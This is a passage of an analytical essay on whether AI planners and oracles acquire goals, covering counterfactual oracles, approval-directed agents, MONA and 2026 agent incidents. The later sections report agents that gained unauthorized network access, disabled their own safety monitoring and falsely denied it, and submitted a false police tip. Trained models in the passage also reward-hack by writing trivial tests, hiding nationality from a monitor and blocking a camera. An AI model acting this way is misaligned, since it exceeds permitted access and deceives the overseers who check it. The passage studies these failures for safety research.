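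Oesterheld and colleagues show that for questions with two possible answers, designers can choose a scoring rule under which a forecaster scores best by reporting almost honestly, if the forecast's influence is limited. No scoring rule can guarantee this when there are more than two answers. A plan usually has many possible results, so better scoring alone won't solve the problem.

It is unclear which treatment ordinary training would produce. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that a language model trained on old text had no influence on that text, so training doesn't favor models that take their own influence into account over models that ignore it. The paper warns that a model that does take its influence into account could prefer worlds where people are dead, because they are easier to predict than living people.

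In 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* conceded that even a purely predictive AI could in effect choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to give. A more recent design takes that choice away from the predictor. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training a predictor on a fixed set of data, with no reward for what its answers cause. It can still predict the effects of its answers, because it treats each one as something imposed from outside. An answer q to a question y is consistent if

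q = Q(y, given that the system announces q),

where Q is the predictor's estimate. In the bank example, the predictor would confirm that 10%, 60% and 90% are all consistent, and a separate program would choose among them by rules that people have written and can inspect. Someone still has to prefer a world without a bank run, but that preference is now in the separate program.

This is the best argument so far that a model can include itself without having goals, but it concerns a design that nobody has yet built in full. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if such predictors are rare to begin with and training doesn't happen to favour them. They give reasons for both conditions but don't prove them. They also note that people could use a safe predictor as a component of an agent.

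### An oracle that expects no readers

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle makes a different assumption, that nobody will read the answer. In the version by Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, a random event E occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and scores the answer. When people do get to read the answer, the oracle shuts down first and earns nothing. Its reward is

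R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if E occurs and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, and S is a score that rewards honest estimates. The best answer is therefore the expected value of F given that nobody reads it. Manipulating readers earns nothing, because the oracle has no readers whenever it earns a reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for published ones.

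This kind of error is useful for warnings. If the oracle forecasts that the vaccine campaign will reach only 60 villages, the ministry can send more trucks and prove it wrong. But the design suits forecasts better than plans, because nobody can carry out a plan that nobody has read. An automatic system would have to dispatch the trucks itself to score a plan fairly. The oracle's output would then affect the world in the cases that earn a reward, and the original incentive would return.

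Even a forecast can go wrong if it goes unread and the ministry asks a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle may base its forecast on people reading the second's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes hiding answers only inside the planner's model, so the ministry can read every real answer. But the answers are only as good as the model's predictions about a world without them.

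### Advice scored as if the client accepts it

In his 2019 report, Drexler applies the third treatment to plans. He argues that an adviser that optimizes for results will distort its estimates of costs and risks so that clients accept its advice. The adviser gains nothing from this distortion if it instead optimizes for results assuming the client accepts, because the expected value of an outcome, given an action, does not depend on how likely the action is.

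Suppose a plan reaches 90 villages if the ministry adopts it and 60 if it doesn't. The planner can describe the plan honestly or slant the description:

| Wording | Chance of adoption | Average result | Result if adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75 | 90 |
| Slanted | 0.9 | 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 60 = 87 | 90 |

Slanting the description gains the planner 12 villages if it maximizes the average result, but nothing if it maximizes the result given that its plan is adopted. This answers Yudkowsky's claim that a planner must treat its readers as part of the problem, because the second kind of planner can know exactly how to persuade the official and have no use for that knowledge. But since honest and slanted wordings score the same, it also has no reason to prefer the honest one, so designers would have to reward honesty separately.

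The argument assumes that wording affects only whether the ministry adopts the plan. Suppose the slanted document includes a false report of an epidemic, and drivers who believe it work longer hours and reach 93 villages. If the ministry adopts the plan, the false document now leads to a better result than an accurate one. To remove the incentive to include the false report, the plan has to be scored as if people carry it out in a standard way, whatever the accompanying text says.

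A plan's adoption can also be evidence about the world. Suppose trucks in good condition would reach 100 villages, worn trucks would reach 80, and the planner considers the two conditions equally likely. If it words the plan so alarmingly that only an official with good trucks would accept it, the average result among cases of adoption rises from 90 to 100, even though the trucks are no better. To avoid this, the model has to treat adoption as imposed from outside, as Bengio and colleagues do with the predictor's answers, rather than average over only the cases in which the official would have agreed.

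With both repairs, the argument holds for the wording but not for the choice of plan. The plan that takes the clinics' fuel still scores 97, more than hiring trucks. If it works by deceiving the clinic directors, the deception still counts in its favour, because the score is conditional only on the official's consent. The plan would score 97 even if officials rejected it 99 times out of 100. Drexler suggests that advisers offer several options with their costs, benefits and risks, so that the client can weigh them without relying on a single score.

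It is also hard to train an adviser this way. The ministry carries out only one plan, so it can check only one forecast. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that ordinary scores for honest forecasting fail in this situation. Suppose hired trucks will reach either 80 or 100 villages with equal probability, while the ministry's own trucks will reach exactly 80. An honest adviser forecasts 90 for the hired trucks, the ministry chooses them, and the forecast is off by 10. If an adviser instead forecasts 70 for the hired trucks and 80 for the ministry's own, the ministry uses its own trucks. The forecast of 80 is then exactly right, and the ministry never tests the false forecast of 70.

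*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes the same weakness in markets that always select the option with the best forecast. The ministry could counter it by sometimes picking a plan at random and giving those rare tests extra weight, but then it would sometimes have to carry out a plan it considers worse.

Drexler's own main worry is that if developers compete for users, the most popular advisers may be the ones whose advice is most appealing, however each piece of advice is scored. Selection among advisers would then reward persuasion, even though the scoring was meant to leave advisers with nothing to gain from it.

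### Plans too large to write down

All of this assumes that the planner can produce a complete plan. Soares argues that for hard tasks it can't, because the world is too large and chaotic. If each day of the campaign could bring any of three road reports, 30 days allow about 200 trillion sequences of reports, and a complete plan would need instructions for each. Research is even harder to plan, because a scientist who gets a surprising result may have to rethink the whole subject, and a complete plan would have to include that rethinking for every possible result. A reasoner only has to make sense of the results that do occur, so Soares describes reasoners as a way of compressing plans.

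In his view, a planner faced with such a task can do one of four things:

- report that it found no plan
- run out of time or memory
- return a plan that involves running a reasoner as events unfold
- ask for regular observations and return one small step at a time, which people will usually not understand

The first two are useless. In the third case, the reasoner in the plan has to be safe. In the fourth, the planner itself has to be safe, and calling it an oracle only makes people less worried than they should be. Soares allows that a huge amount of fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer without any of this.

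Soares uses the example of chess, where nobody could write down in advance a reply to every possible sequence of moves. Readers objected that a plan can consist of general rules. Good principles help a beginner in positions they don't specifically describe, and a superhuman teacher might find much better principles than people have. This weakens the claim about size, since a rule such as "if a road floods, take the shortest open route" covers trillions of cases in one line. But a person or machine still has to do a small search to find the shortest open route. So the argument shows that plans for changing conditions need some reasoning while they are carried out, but not how much, or that a machine has to do it. In the vaccine campaign, for example, a dispatcher with a map may be enough.

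Demski and Garrabrant describe a related risk for the third case. A search through a rich enough set of solutions may return another searcher with a different target. If the planner's document includes a program to run the campaign, an official can approve the routes for day 1 without having checked what the program will do on day 20.

In his reply about the fourth case, Paul Christiano doubts that a system wants X just because it is good at finding the action that would maximize X. A commenter who took up this point saw no reason why people couldn't ask, at each moment, which action would be best. The commenter argued that asking many times as new things happen does not seem very different from asking once, so if one answer doesn't show that the planner wants the long-term result, many answers don't either.

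Whether this is right depends on what each run takes into account. Suppose clearing a landslide on day 3 means reaching 2 fewer villages that day but 5 more later. A run that scores the total on day 30 will clear the landslide, but one that scores only the current day's deliveries won't, and the campaign will reach fewer villages overall. If a run scores the day-30 total and its model includes future runs, it will also favour steps that keep those runs going and supply them with good data, as in the table at the start of this section. Over many separate runs, a planner with no memory can therefore take a series of steps that protects its own later use.

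Scoring each day's step as though the ministry will accept it doesn't remove this incentive, because the score includes the value of the later runs that follow. Asking many times can therefore differ from asking once, but the difference comes from the 30-day objective and a world model that includes the planner, not from the number of questions. The planner may still have no goal that lasts beyond a single run. The ministry can also stop asking, though it sees only one day's orders at a time and may not notice where they lead.

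### Whether the planner can stay out of its own model

The simplest remedy would be to leave the planner out of its world model. Much of the theory of AI starts with such a model. Demski and Garrabrant call an agent dualistic if it acts on its environment from outside, like a person playing a video game, and embedded if it is part of the environment. Their standard example of a dualistic agent is AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AIXI assumes that the way it chooses stays fixed, whatever happens in the environment.

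A dualistic planner has no reason to protect itself, because no event in its model can harm it. For the same reason, it could recommend draining the generator that powers its own computer. That would matter little if the planner ran only once, but it would be a serious mistake in a campaign that relies on a new run every evening.

An embedded planner is smaller than the world that contains it, and it can't have a complete model even of itself, because that model would be as large as the whole planner. Some questions about itself may also have no correct answer. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a mapmaker who has to draw the route of an unfinished road while the builders look at the map and deliberately build a different route. A planner therefore has to rely on a rough model of itself, which perhaps includes little more than the fact that a document will appear and that people will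 act on it. Even from a model this rough, the planner can work out that the campaign goes better if the computer stays on.

Researchers are also trying to include more of the agent in its world model. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations, and shows that this lets them cooperate in ways that dualistic agents can't. A planner that negotiates with other ministries' planners would benefit from this, so competition may favour world models that include the planner.

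Systems trained on large amounts of text learn about AI whether or not anyone wants them to. In an example from *Conditioning Predictive Models*, OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 wrote a short essay on the future of AI and, when asked to complete a line about the author, attributed the essay to an AI writer. The paper argues that developers probably can't keep a capable model from recognizing that it is answering a prompt, because some features of real data are easier to check than to fake. A more promising option, it argues, is a model that knows its situation and still answers as if the described circumstances were real.

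For capable planners, then, leaving the planner out of the score looks more practical than leaving it out of the model. The ministry's planner could include its computer in its world model but score every plan as though the computer will be switched off on day 12, even if the plan would keep it on. Keeping the computer on would then add nothing to a plan's score, and the ministry would give up the 3 extra villages. But the designers would have to define the planner broadly enough to include copies of its program. If the assumption covers only the ministry's computer, a plan that copies the program to a contractor's machine on day 11 still scores 94.

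## Actions a planner takes while still searching

In the vaccine example so far, the planner has only handed over a document, which an official could always read before anyone acted on it. But searching uses time, computing power and information, and a planner that can obtain these itself may act on the world before it has written anything.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control* (2019), distinguishes two processes that people call optimization. A selection process tries many options, scores each and outputs one. A program that looks for good settings for a neural network can try thousands of bad ones and lose only the time it takes to score them. A control process has only one attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which steers by what its sensors detect and flies one path. Each decision along the way affects the result and changes which options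 remain.

Searching for a plan is selection, whereas running a vaccine campaign is control. Demski notes that the best way known to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it. For example, a chess program considers many moves but plays only one.

A selection process can also contain a control process. A good search algorithm chooses which candidate to examine next instead of following a fixed order. Because each evaluation uses processing power, that choice is a small control problem in which the aim is to find a good candidate quickly. Some algorithms build a model of where the good candidates are likely to be. If each evaluation takes enough processing power, it may even be worth running a second search to plan the next test, in which case the planner contains a smaller planner that manages the search.

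How much control a search needs depends on the resources each evaluation takes. A planner can check every candidate if evaluations take almost no resources, but it has to output one option without testing any if they take an extremely large amount. Demski's borderline case is the bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. Each pull gives the gambler information about a machine but also wins or loses real money. The ministry would be in the same position if it tested a road by sending a loaded truck down it.

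Demski has no formal definition of selection and control, and suspects they may be ways of analysing a system rather than kinds of system. A planner that sends out a truck while still searching needs both kinds of analysis.

### What a check is worth

Suppose one route crosses a bridge that has a 50% chance of being open. The route reaches 98 villages if the bridge is open and 50 if it is closed, an average of 74. A safe route reaches 90 either way, so without more information the planner picks the safe route.

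If the planner can first find out whether the bridge is open, it will use the bridge half the time and the safe route the other half. The expected result is then

0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 90 = 94.

The check is worth up to 4 villages. The planner could write a scouting trip into the plan, as in the example of the flooded road, and the official would then see it. But if the planner can make the check itself, its objective favours checking before it has written a plan.

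The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald (1991), in *Principles of Metareasoning*, applied this reasoning to a program's own computations, which they treated as actions with costs and benefits. For any step s that a planner could take before it answers,

value of s = expected score of the best plan after s − expected score of the best plan now − cost of s.

The formula applies to both thinking and inquiring. If the ministry already had aerial photographs of the bridge, and one village would be lost during the hour it took to study them, that hour of computation would be worth 3 villages. A phone call that gave the same answer with the same loss would also be worth 3.

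A step has value only if it might change the choice of plan. If the bridge is open with probability p, the check is worth 8p villages for p up to 5/6. At 5/6, the two routes look equally good and the check is worth the most, about 6.7 villages. Above 5/6, its value falls, reaching zero when the bridge is certain to be open.

Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation, and a program could go on estimating forever. Russell and Wefald avoided this with approximations, such as valuing each computation as if the program would act immediately afterwards.

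Nothing in the formula depends on whether a step is permitted. Suppose the planner has these options before it writes its plan:

| Step | Cost in villages | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90 |
| Phone the district engineer and wait for an answer | 2 | 92 |
| Open a road camera without permission | 0 | 94 |
| Send another district's repair crew to make sure the bridge is open | 1 | 97 |

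The camera ranks above the phone call because the score doesn't account for permission. The repair ranks above both, although it raises the score of the best available plan by changing the roads rather than checking their condition. If the document had proposed the repair, the official could have removed it, but the crew leaves before the official receives the document.

### Two kinds of accident

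Scoring a plan as though people will carry it out removes the planner's reason to slant the document. A reader of the 2021 conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky asked why that wouldn't be enough to make such a planner safe. Steven Byrnes replied in a comment with the example of an AI that people ask for a plan to build nanobots (molecular machines).

The first risk Byrnes described is that the AI returns a booby trap that looks like a nanobot plan. People could guard against this by making sure the AI is really trying to produce the plan, which Byrnes thought would mean solving the whole alignment problem. They could instead study the plan until they understood it thoroughly, though Byrnes was unsure how anyone could be confident that they did.

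The second risk is that the AI breaks out of its computer and takes over the world while people think it is still working on the plan. Reading the finished plan carefully would not prevent this. Byrnes argued that finding a very hard plan requires a system that pursues subgoals as it works, such as learning more about boron chemistry. The AI could do that by reading an article, which is harmless, or by seizing more computers to study boron, and Byrnes knew of no way to guarantee that a powerful AI would take only harmless steps.

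The second risk arises only when a planner chooses its own intermediate steps by their expected contribution to the objective, and some of those steps affect things outside the computer. A program that examines candidates in a fixed order never evaluates whether a phone call would help, so it returns the safe route and stops. A chess engine may choose which positions to examine next, but its only options are computations.

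Such a planner need not deceive anyone. For example, the planner that sent the repair crew could return an excellent plan and mention the crew in it.

John Wentworth replied to Byrnes that neither risk was central, and that the main difficulty is posing a problem that captures what people actually want. The bridge example has this difficulty too, because the ministry has to specify what the planner may do to find a plan, as well as what the plan should achieve.

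Karnofsky's tool would avoid the second risk, because it would only report that knowing the state of the bridge is worth 4 villages and leave the phone call to an official. This arrangement works well for one bridge but would be very slow for a search that needs ten thousand lookups. Developers now commonly let AI agents use web browsers and run programs themselves.

### What agents did in 2026

These agents are language models that work in a loop, taking a step and reading the result until they have something to return. It is unclear whether they compare candidate plans internally the way plan search does. But many of their tasks require only an answer, and the agents act on other computers to find it.

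The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave a task of this kind to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organizations. The institute had asked only for data from the simulated network, so the harm came entirely from how the model looked for it.

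Four similar incidents had occurred in tests run by one of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. After finding the fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

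In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added milder cases. Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and said that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

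We cannot tell from this report how common such behaviour is, because Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they happened (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such actions.

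According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and perform them. On July 18, it came to a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and submitted an invented tip through a police tip form. The police flagged the tip as spam. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. This case is weak evidence about planners, because filling in the form was the example task itself and did not remove an obstacle or serve a further result.

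On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, covering the previous six months. In one, an agent removed the "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). By October 16 the total had reached 19 cases, most of them from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

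On October 20, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had interfered with their own safety monitoring (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*). One agent then falsely denied doing so (Collins, 2026, *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*). ABC News reported that the agents had taken routine instructions as permission (2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). OpenAI said the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

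### Over-persistence or obstacle removal

"Over-persistence" suggests an agent that pursues its assigned task too hard and has no aim beyond it. That description matches Drexler's picture and fits the four incidents in the partner's tests well. Anthropic found that the models never deviated from trying to solve their exercises, never tried to hide what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop the task. An agent with a separate aim would have had a use for continued access to a real network.

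In Yudkowsky's view, getting around obstacles is part of searching for outcomes, and nothing in the search itself protects the obstacles that people want to keep. For example, an agent that needs some data could treat a password blocking its access the same way it treats a software bug.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three incidents to motivated reasoning and recklessness. The models may have interpreted signs of a real network in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they were willing to do harm for the narrow goal of solving the exercise. If motivated reasoning were the whole explanation, these incidents would resemble the flooded road, where the planner chose badly because its world model was wrong. But when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos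 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. This looks more like the plan that took the clinics' fuel, where the planner could predict the harm but gave it too little weight.

Within a single task, the two readings predict much the same behaviour. Drexler's argument excludes only steps whose benefits fall outside the limits of the score. Breaking into a computer to find the answer has a benefit within those limits, so the argument doesn't exclude it unless the score also penalizes the intrusion. The incidents are therefore evidence against the hope that bounding a task is enough to bound an agent's actions, but they don't show that the agents had preferences extending beyond the task.

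The false denial is harder to interpret. Disabling a monitor might help an agent finish its work, but denying it afterwards doesn't obviously help. The agent may have lied to keep people from undoing the change, or it may just have written an inaccurate status report. Telling these explanations apart takes experiments that vary what the agent stands to gain.

An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence about where obstacle removal comes from. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments where it could earn reward by cheating. In simulations afterwards, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other organizations' systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations, and so did several of Anthropic's public models.

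The training probably changed what the model was willing to do much more than how well it could search. This supports Drexler, because it suggests that a capable agent doesn't have to remove obstacles so ruthlessly. But Yudkowsky's claim is about what current methods produce by default, and developers have trouble keeping cheating out of training. During a freeze of about a month that began in April, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It suspects that flaws it missed contributed to the incidents.

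Anthropic has responded by limiting the steps themselves. It now asks outside testers to state in every prompt which targets and actions are off limits, and to phrase this as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than a claim about the environment, which may turn out to be false. Testers should also confirm that a task is solvable, since agents that can't complete a task as intended often look for other ways. A separate classifier blocks attempts to escape a test environment and ends the run. The version for training had to be different so that it wouldn't give models an incentive to evade it.

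In the ministry's case, a rule against using cameras or repair crews without permission would leave the planner with the phone call and an expected 92 villages.

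## Scoring plans by approval instead of by outcome

A rule about cameras and repair crews, or a charge on clinic fuel, helps only if someone at the ministry thought of those things beforehand. In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed a design that doesn't depend on listing them in advance. The AI estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called this approval-directed behaviour, as opposed to goal-directed behaviour.

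In a later post, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano compares the two designs. A goal-directed designer formulates a utility function U and builds an agent that maximizes it. An approval-directed agent instead maximizes V(a), the extent to which its operator would consider action a good on reflection. In plan search, this means replacing U(M(p)) with V(p), the rating that an official would give plan p after thinking it over:

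| Plan | Villages reached | Predicted approval |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry's usual trucks | 80 | 0.7 |
| Hired trucks | 90 | 0.9 |
| Trucks running on clinic fuel | 97 | 0.1 |

A planner that scores plans by counting villages returns the third plan, while one that scores them by approval returns the plan with hired trucks. The second planner correctly predicts that the official would object to dark clinics, so nobody had to assign a value to the fuel.

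### Moving foresight to the overseer

In the landslide example, only a planner that scored the total on day 30 would clear the road, and that score also gave it a reason to keep its own computer running. An approval-directed planner can consider one day's step at a time and still clear the road, provided the official would look ahead and see that clearing it is worthwhile in the long run. For this planner, keeping its computer on scores well only if the official thinks it's a good idea.

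A planner scored this way can't use foresight the official lacks. Christiano accepted that the less able of the two, the AI or the overseer, limits the quality of the decisions. In chess, such an agent would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. He hoped to raise the limit by starting with a weak AI and a human overseer and improving both together. He thought the overseer's task was manageable because rating an action is much easier than judging outcomes, which for a powerful AI could mean evaluating the entire future.

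Ratings also have to reflect how much is at stake. In Christiano's example, an AI thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the AI drives. If the overseer instead rates a needless detour 0.995, the detour's expected rating is 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1, or slightly more than 0.995, so the AI takes the detour. An overseer who wants sensible behaviour under uncertainty therefore has to put something much like a utility function into the ratings.

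Christiano expected mistakes in this design to be milder than mistakes in a goal. If the overseer barely looks at the options, the agent will be careless, and someone will soon notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, however, has a reason to hide the error.

### What the planner prefers now

Suppose the planner learns that the hired trucks are in poor repair and will reach only 60 villages, but predicts that the official, who trusts the hire company, would still rate the plan 0.9. It returns the plan anyway, so its score doesn't measure how many villages the plan would reach. This is also a good reason to define approval as the rating of an official who has all the planner's relevant information.

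The plan gets 0.9 whether or not the official ever reads it, so the score isn't about the official's state of mind either. This preference is about plans, one of the kinds distinguished earlier. The official's concern for villages and clinics affects the choice only by affecting which plans the official would endorse. If a new official cared only about the count, the same planner would return the third plan.

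One reader objected that going through every action and keeping the one with the highest expected rating is the goal-directed procedure again. The search does still maximize a criterion, but it now scores actions by expected approval instead of by their outcomes.

Christiano reports a more fundamental objection from Yudkowsky. A system that learns to predict a human might learn that the human approves of whatever maximizes expected utility, for some notion of utility. If that notion is wrong, the system could kill its users. Similarly, a vaccine planner trained on a year of routine campaigns might learn that officials approve of whatever reaches the most villages. It would then predict high approval for the third plan, and V(p) would amount to U(M(p)). So scoring plans by approval keeps preferences over world states out of the planner only if the learned model of approval isn't itself a score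 on world states.

Predicting approval also takes steps, and a planner might open a road camera to help it predict what the official will say. Christiano proposed choosing those steps by approval too. The official would presumably rate the phone call above the unauthorized camera, so the planner would make the call. Approval can't choose every step, because working out what someone would approve of itself takes steps. At some level the program just executes its instructions, as a goal-directed program also does.

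### Ngo's proposal

Approval is one property a planner could look for in a plan. In the 2021 conversations, Shah's draft summary credited Ngo with the more general suggestion that a system might plan effectively towards properties of its plans, such as deference to a human user, rather than outcomes in the real world. Ngo amended this to say that the system would primarily aim for plans with certain properties "that aren't just about outcomes in the world".

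The word "just" implies that the planner still has to care whether its plans would work, since a perfectly deferential plan that delivers no vaccine is useless. The proposed score therefore combines the predicted outcome with other features of the plan.

In Shah's summary, Yudkowsky replied that such systems are certainly possible, because the space of possible minds is very large, but difficult to build, because these features tend to weaken consequentialist reasoning. The first very capable systems will therefore probably not have them. Yudkowsky disputed other parts of the draft but not this answer. Shah thought proposals like Ngo's don't solve the problem but raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes fatal, possibly by enough for people to do what they need to do before AI reaches that level.

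Nobody in this exchange called scoring plans by approval incoherent, so the disagreement is about how much is lost by doing it. In the vaccine case, the loss is 7 villages. For a task that no overseer understands, the loss might be nearly everything the planner could have contributed.

### Models of approval

The predictions could come from the models of human opinion that Drexler proposed in his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with observing that existing writing contains much information about what people think of actions and their effects. Developers could train the models on news, history, fiction, advice columns, law and philosophy, and add the results of public challenges to find the models' errors. Drexler notes that such a predictive model is not itself a rational agent.

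Christiano's agent maximizes predicted approval, whereas Drexler would use predicted approval as a source of prior expectations and common-sense constraints on other services. For example, the ministry could discard every plan with predicted approval below 0.5 and choose the remaining plan that reaches the most villages, which is again to hire trucks. When approval is used as a constraint, the model only has to identify unacceptable plans and doesn't have to rank the acceptable ones. But a strong search can still exploit the model's mistakes.

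### Turner's two children

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that an AI whose only aim is to find highly rated plans will look for plans that fool the rater. Turner imagines a mother who wants her child to work hard and behave well. She could raise a child who cares about working hard and behaving well, or one who cares about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work and good behavior.

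At first the two children act alike. Then the second child's model of the mother improves enough to include her crush on the gym teacher, which makes her rate any plan that involves being near the teacher a little too highly. The child starts putting less effort into schoolwork and spending more time near the gym. After becoming much smarter, the child discovers that writing strange scribbles on a blackboard, with head tilted at a particular angle, makes the model return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The first child has no reason to write the scribbles, because they don't involve hard work.

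The argument applies even if the rater is just a formula inside the planner and nobody tampers with a real rater. It therefore applies to U(M(p)) as much as to V(p). Turner expects a strong enough search over real-world plans to find ones that exploit errors in any score people can write, even one for petting dogs. This is the optimizer's curse from the flooded road example, but it is worse here because a planner that understands the rater can deliberately look for its errors.

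A common response is that judging plans is easier than producing them, so a rater that improved along with the planner could stay ahead of it. Turner replies that this advantage disappears when the planner knows how the rater works and designs plans to exploit the rater. Setting a maximum rating doesn't obviously help, because many bad plans might also reach it.

Limiting the search is more promising. Years earlier, a critic of Christiano's proposal pointed out that trying every possible sequence of actions on a simulated overseer would eventually find one that brainwashes the overseer into approving. A defender answered that the overseer should be smarter than the process that generates the actions, and that rating single actions would at least avoid searching for whole sequences that do this. The defender added that the brainwashing happens when someone describes the sequence to the overseer,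 so carrying it out need not do any harm, though it need not do any good either.

Turner agrees that the curse comes in degrees. Someone who compares three research projects in a bad mood may pass over the best one, but that mistake is not catastrophic. Much the same is true of a planner comparing three ways to send trucks. The objection is strongest for the planners Yudkowsky has in mind, which search enormous numbers of plans that no person would have thought of.

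Turner prefers an AI like the first child, which cares about the thing itself. But Turner also expects that child, as it grows more intelligent, to work out how its values might drift and to prevent this. Preventing such drift is one of Bostrom's convergent subgoals. Turner's way of protecting the rater therefore gives the AI the kind of lasting goal that approval-direction was supposed to avoid.

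### Predicting approval and obtaining it

A planner that predicts approval differs from one that tries to get it. Suppose a fourth plan begins by having the official transferred and replaced by someone who signs everything. This plan easily scores highest if the planner maximizes the chance of a signature, but close to zero if it maximizes the rating that the present official would give on reflection. Only the planner that maximizes the chance of a signature is judging plans by a state of the world, in which someone signs the form. It would also have a reason to slant its advice, as described earlier.

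Scoring by approval can be hard to separate from scoring by outcome when the planner learns what approval is from examples. In one version of Christiano's design, the overseer can enter a rating for an action after the AI has taken it, and the AI learns to predict these ratings. Christiano thought the AI wouldn't try to manipulate them, because it just picks the action with the best predicted rating. A commenter replied that the AI could learn to predict the top rating of 1 for any action that takes over the rating input, and would then choose such an action. One remedy is to have the overseer rate descriptions of actions before anyone carries them out, so that an action can't change its own rating.

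### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. They use approval as the reward in training, which Turner's argument doesn't rule out, since it concerns trained systems that aim at ratings. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action at step i that maximizes

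r_i + the expected value of (r_(i+1) + … + r_T),

where r_i is the reward for step i and T is the last step. MONA replaces the later rewards with A_i, an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be, so training favours the action that maximizes

r_i + A_i.

The overseer must make the forecast without seeing what the action leads to. The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through several steps that together do something its designers would not want.

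Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods in three environments, giving both the same rewards. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid and correct tests, but no extra reward for covering the problem well. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list already in order and wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. It got a higher measured reward than the MONA model, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

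In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application and then decided from the summary alone whether to accept it. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor. It hid nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about as well as it could using cash flow alone, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

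The third was a small grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect twice the reward. The agent learned to block the camera under ordinary training but not under MONA.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, when choosing an action, a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. But it does have an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for instance by making a bad step look good to a human rater. MONA therefore does not prevent cheating that fits into a single step, such as writing code that lists the expected answers to the tests.

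The approval must also be a real forecast. One version of the loan task replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision. The hidden signals came back, because the summaries could now influence the copy. A prediction market could fail in the same way if traders noticed the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward.

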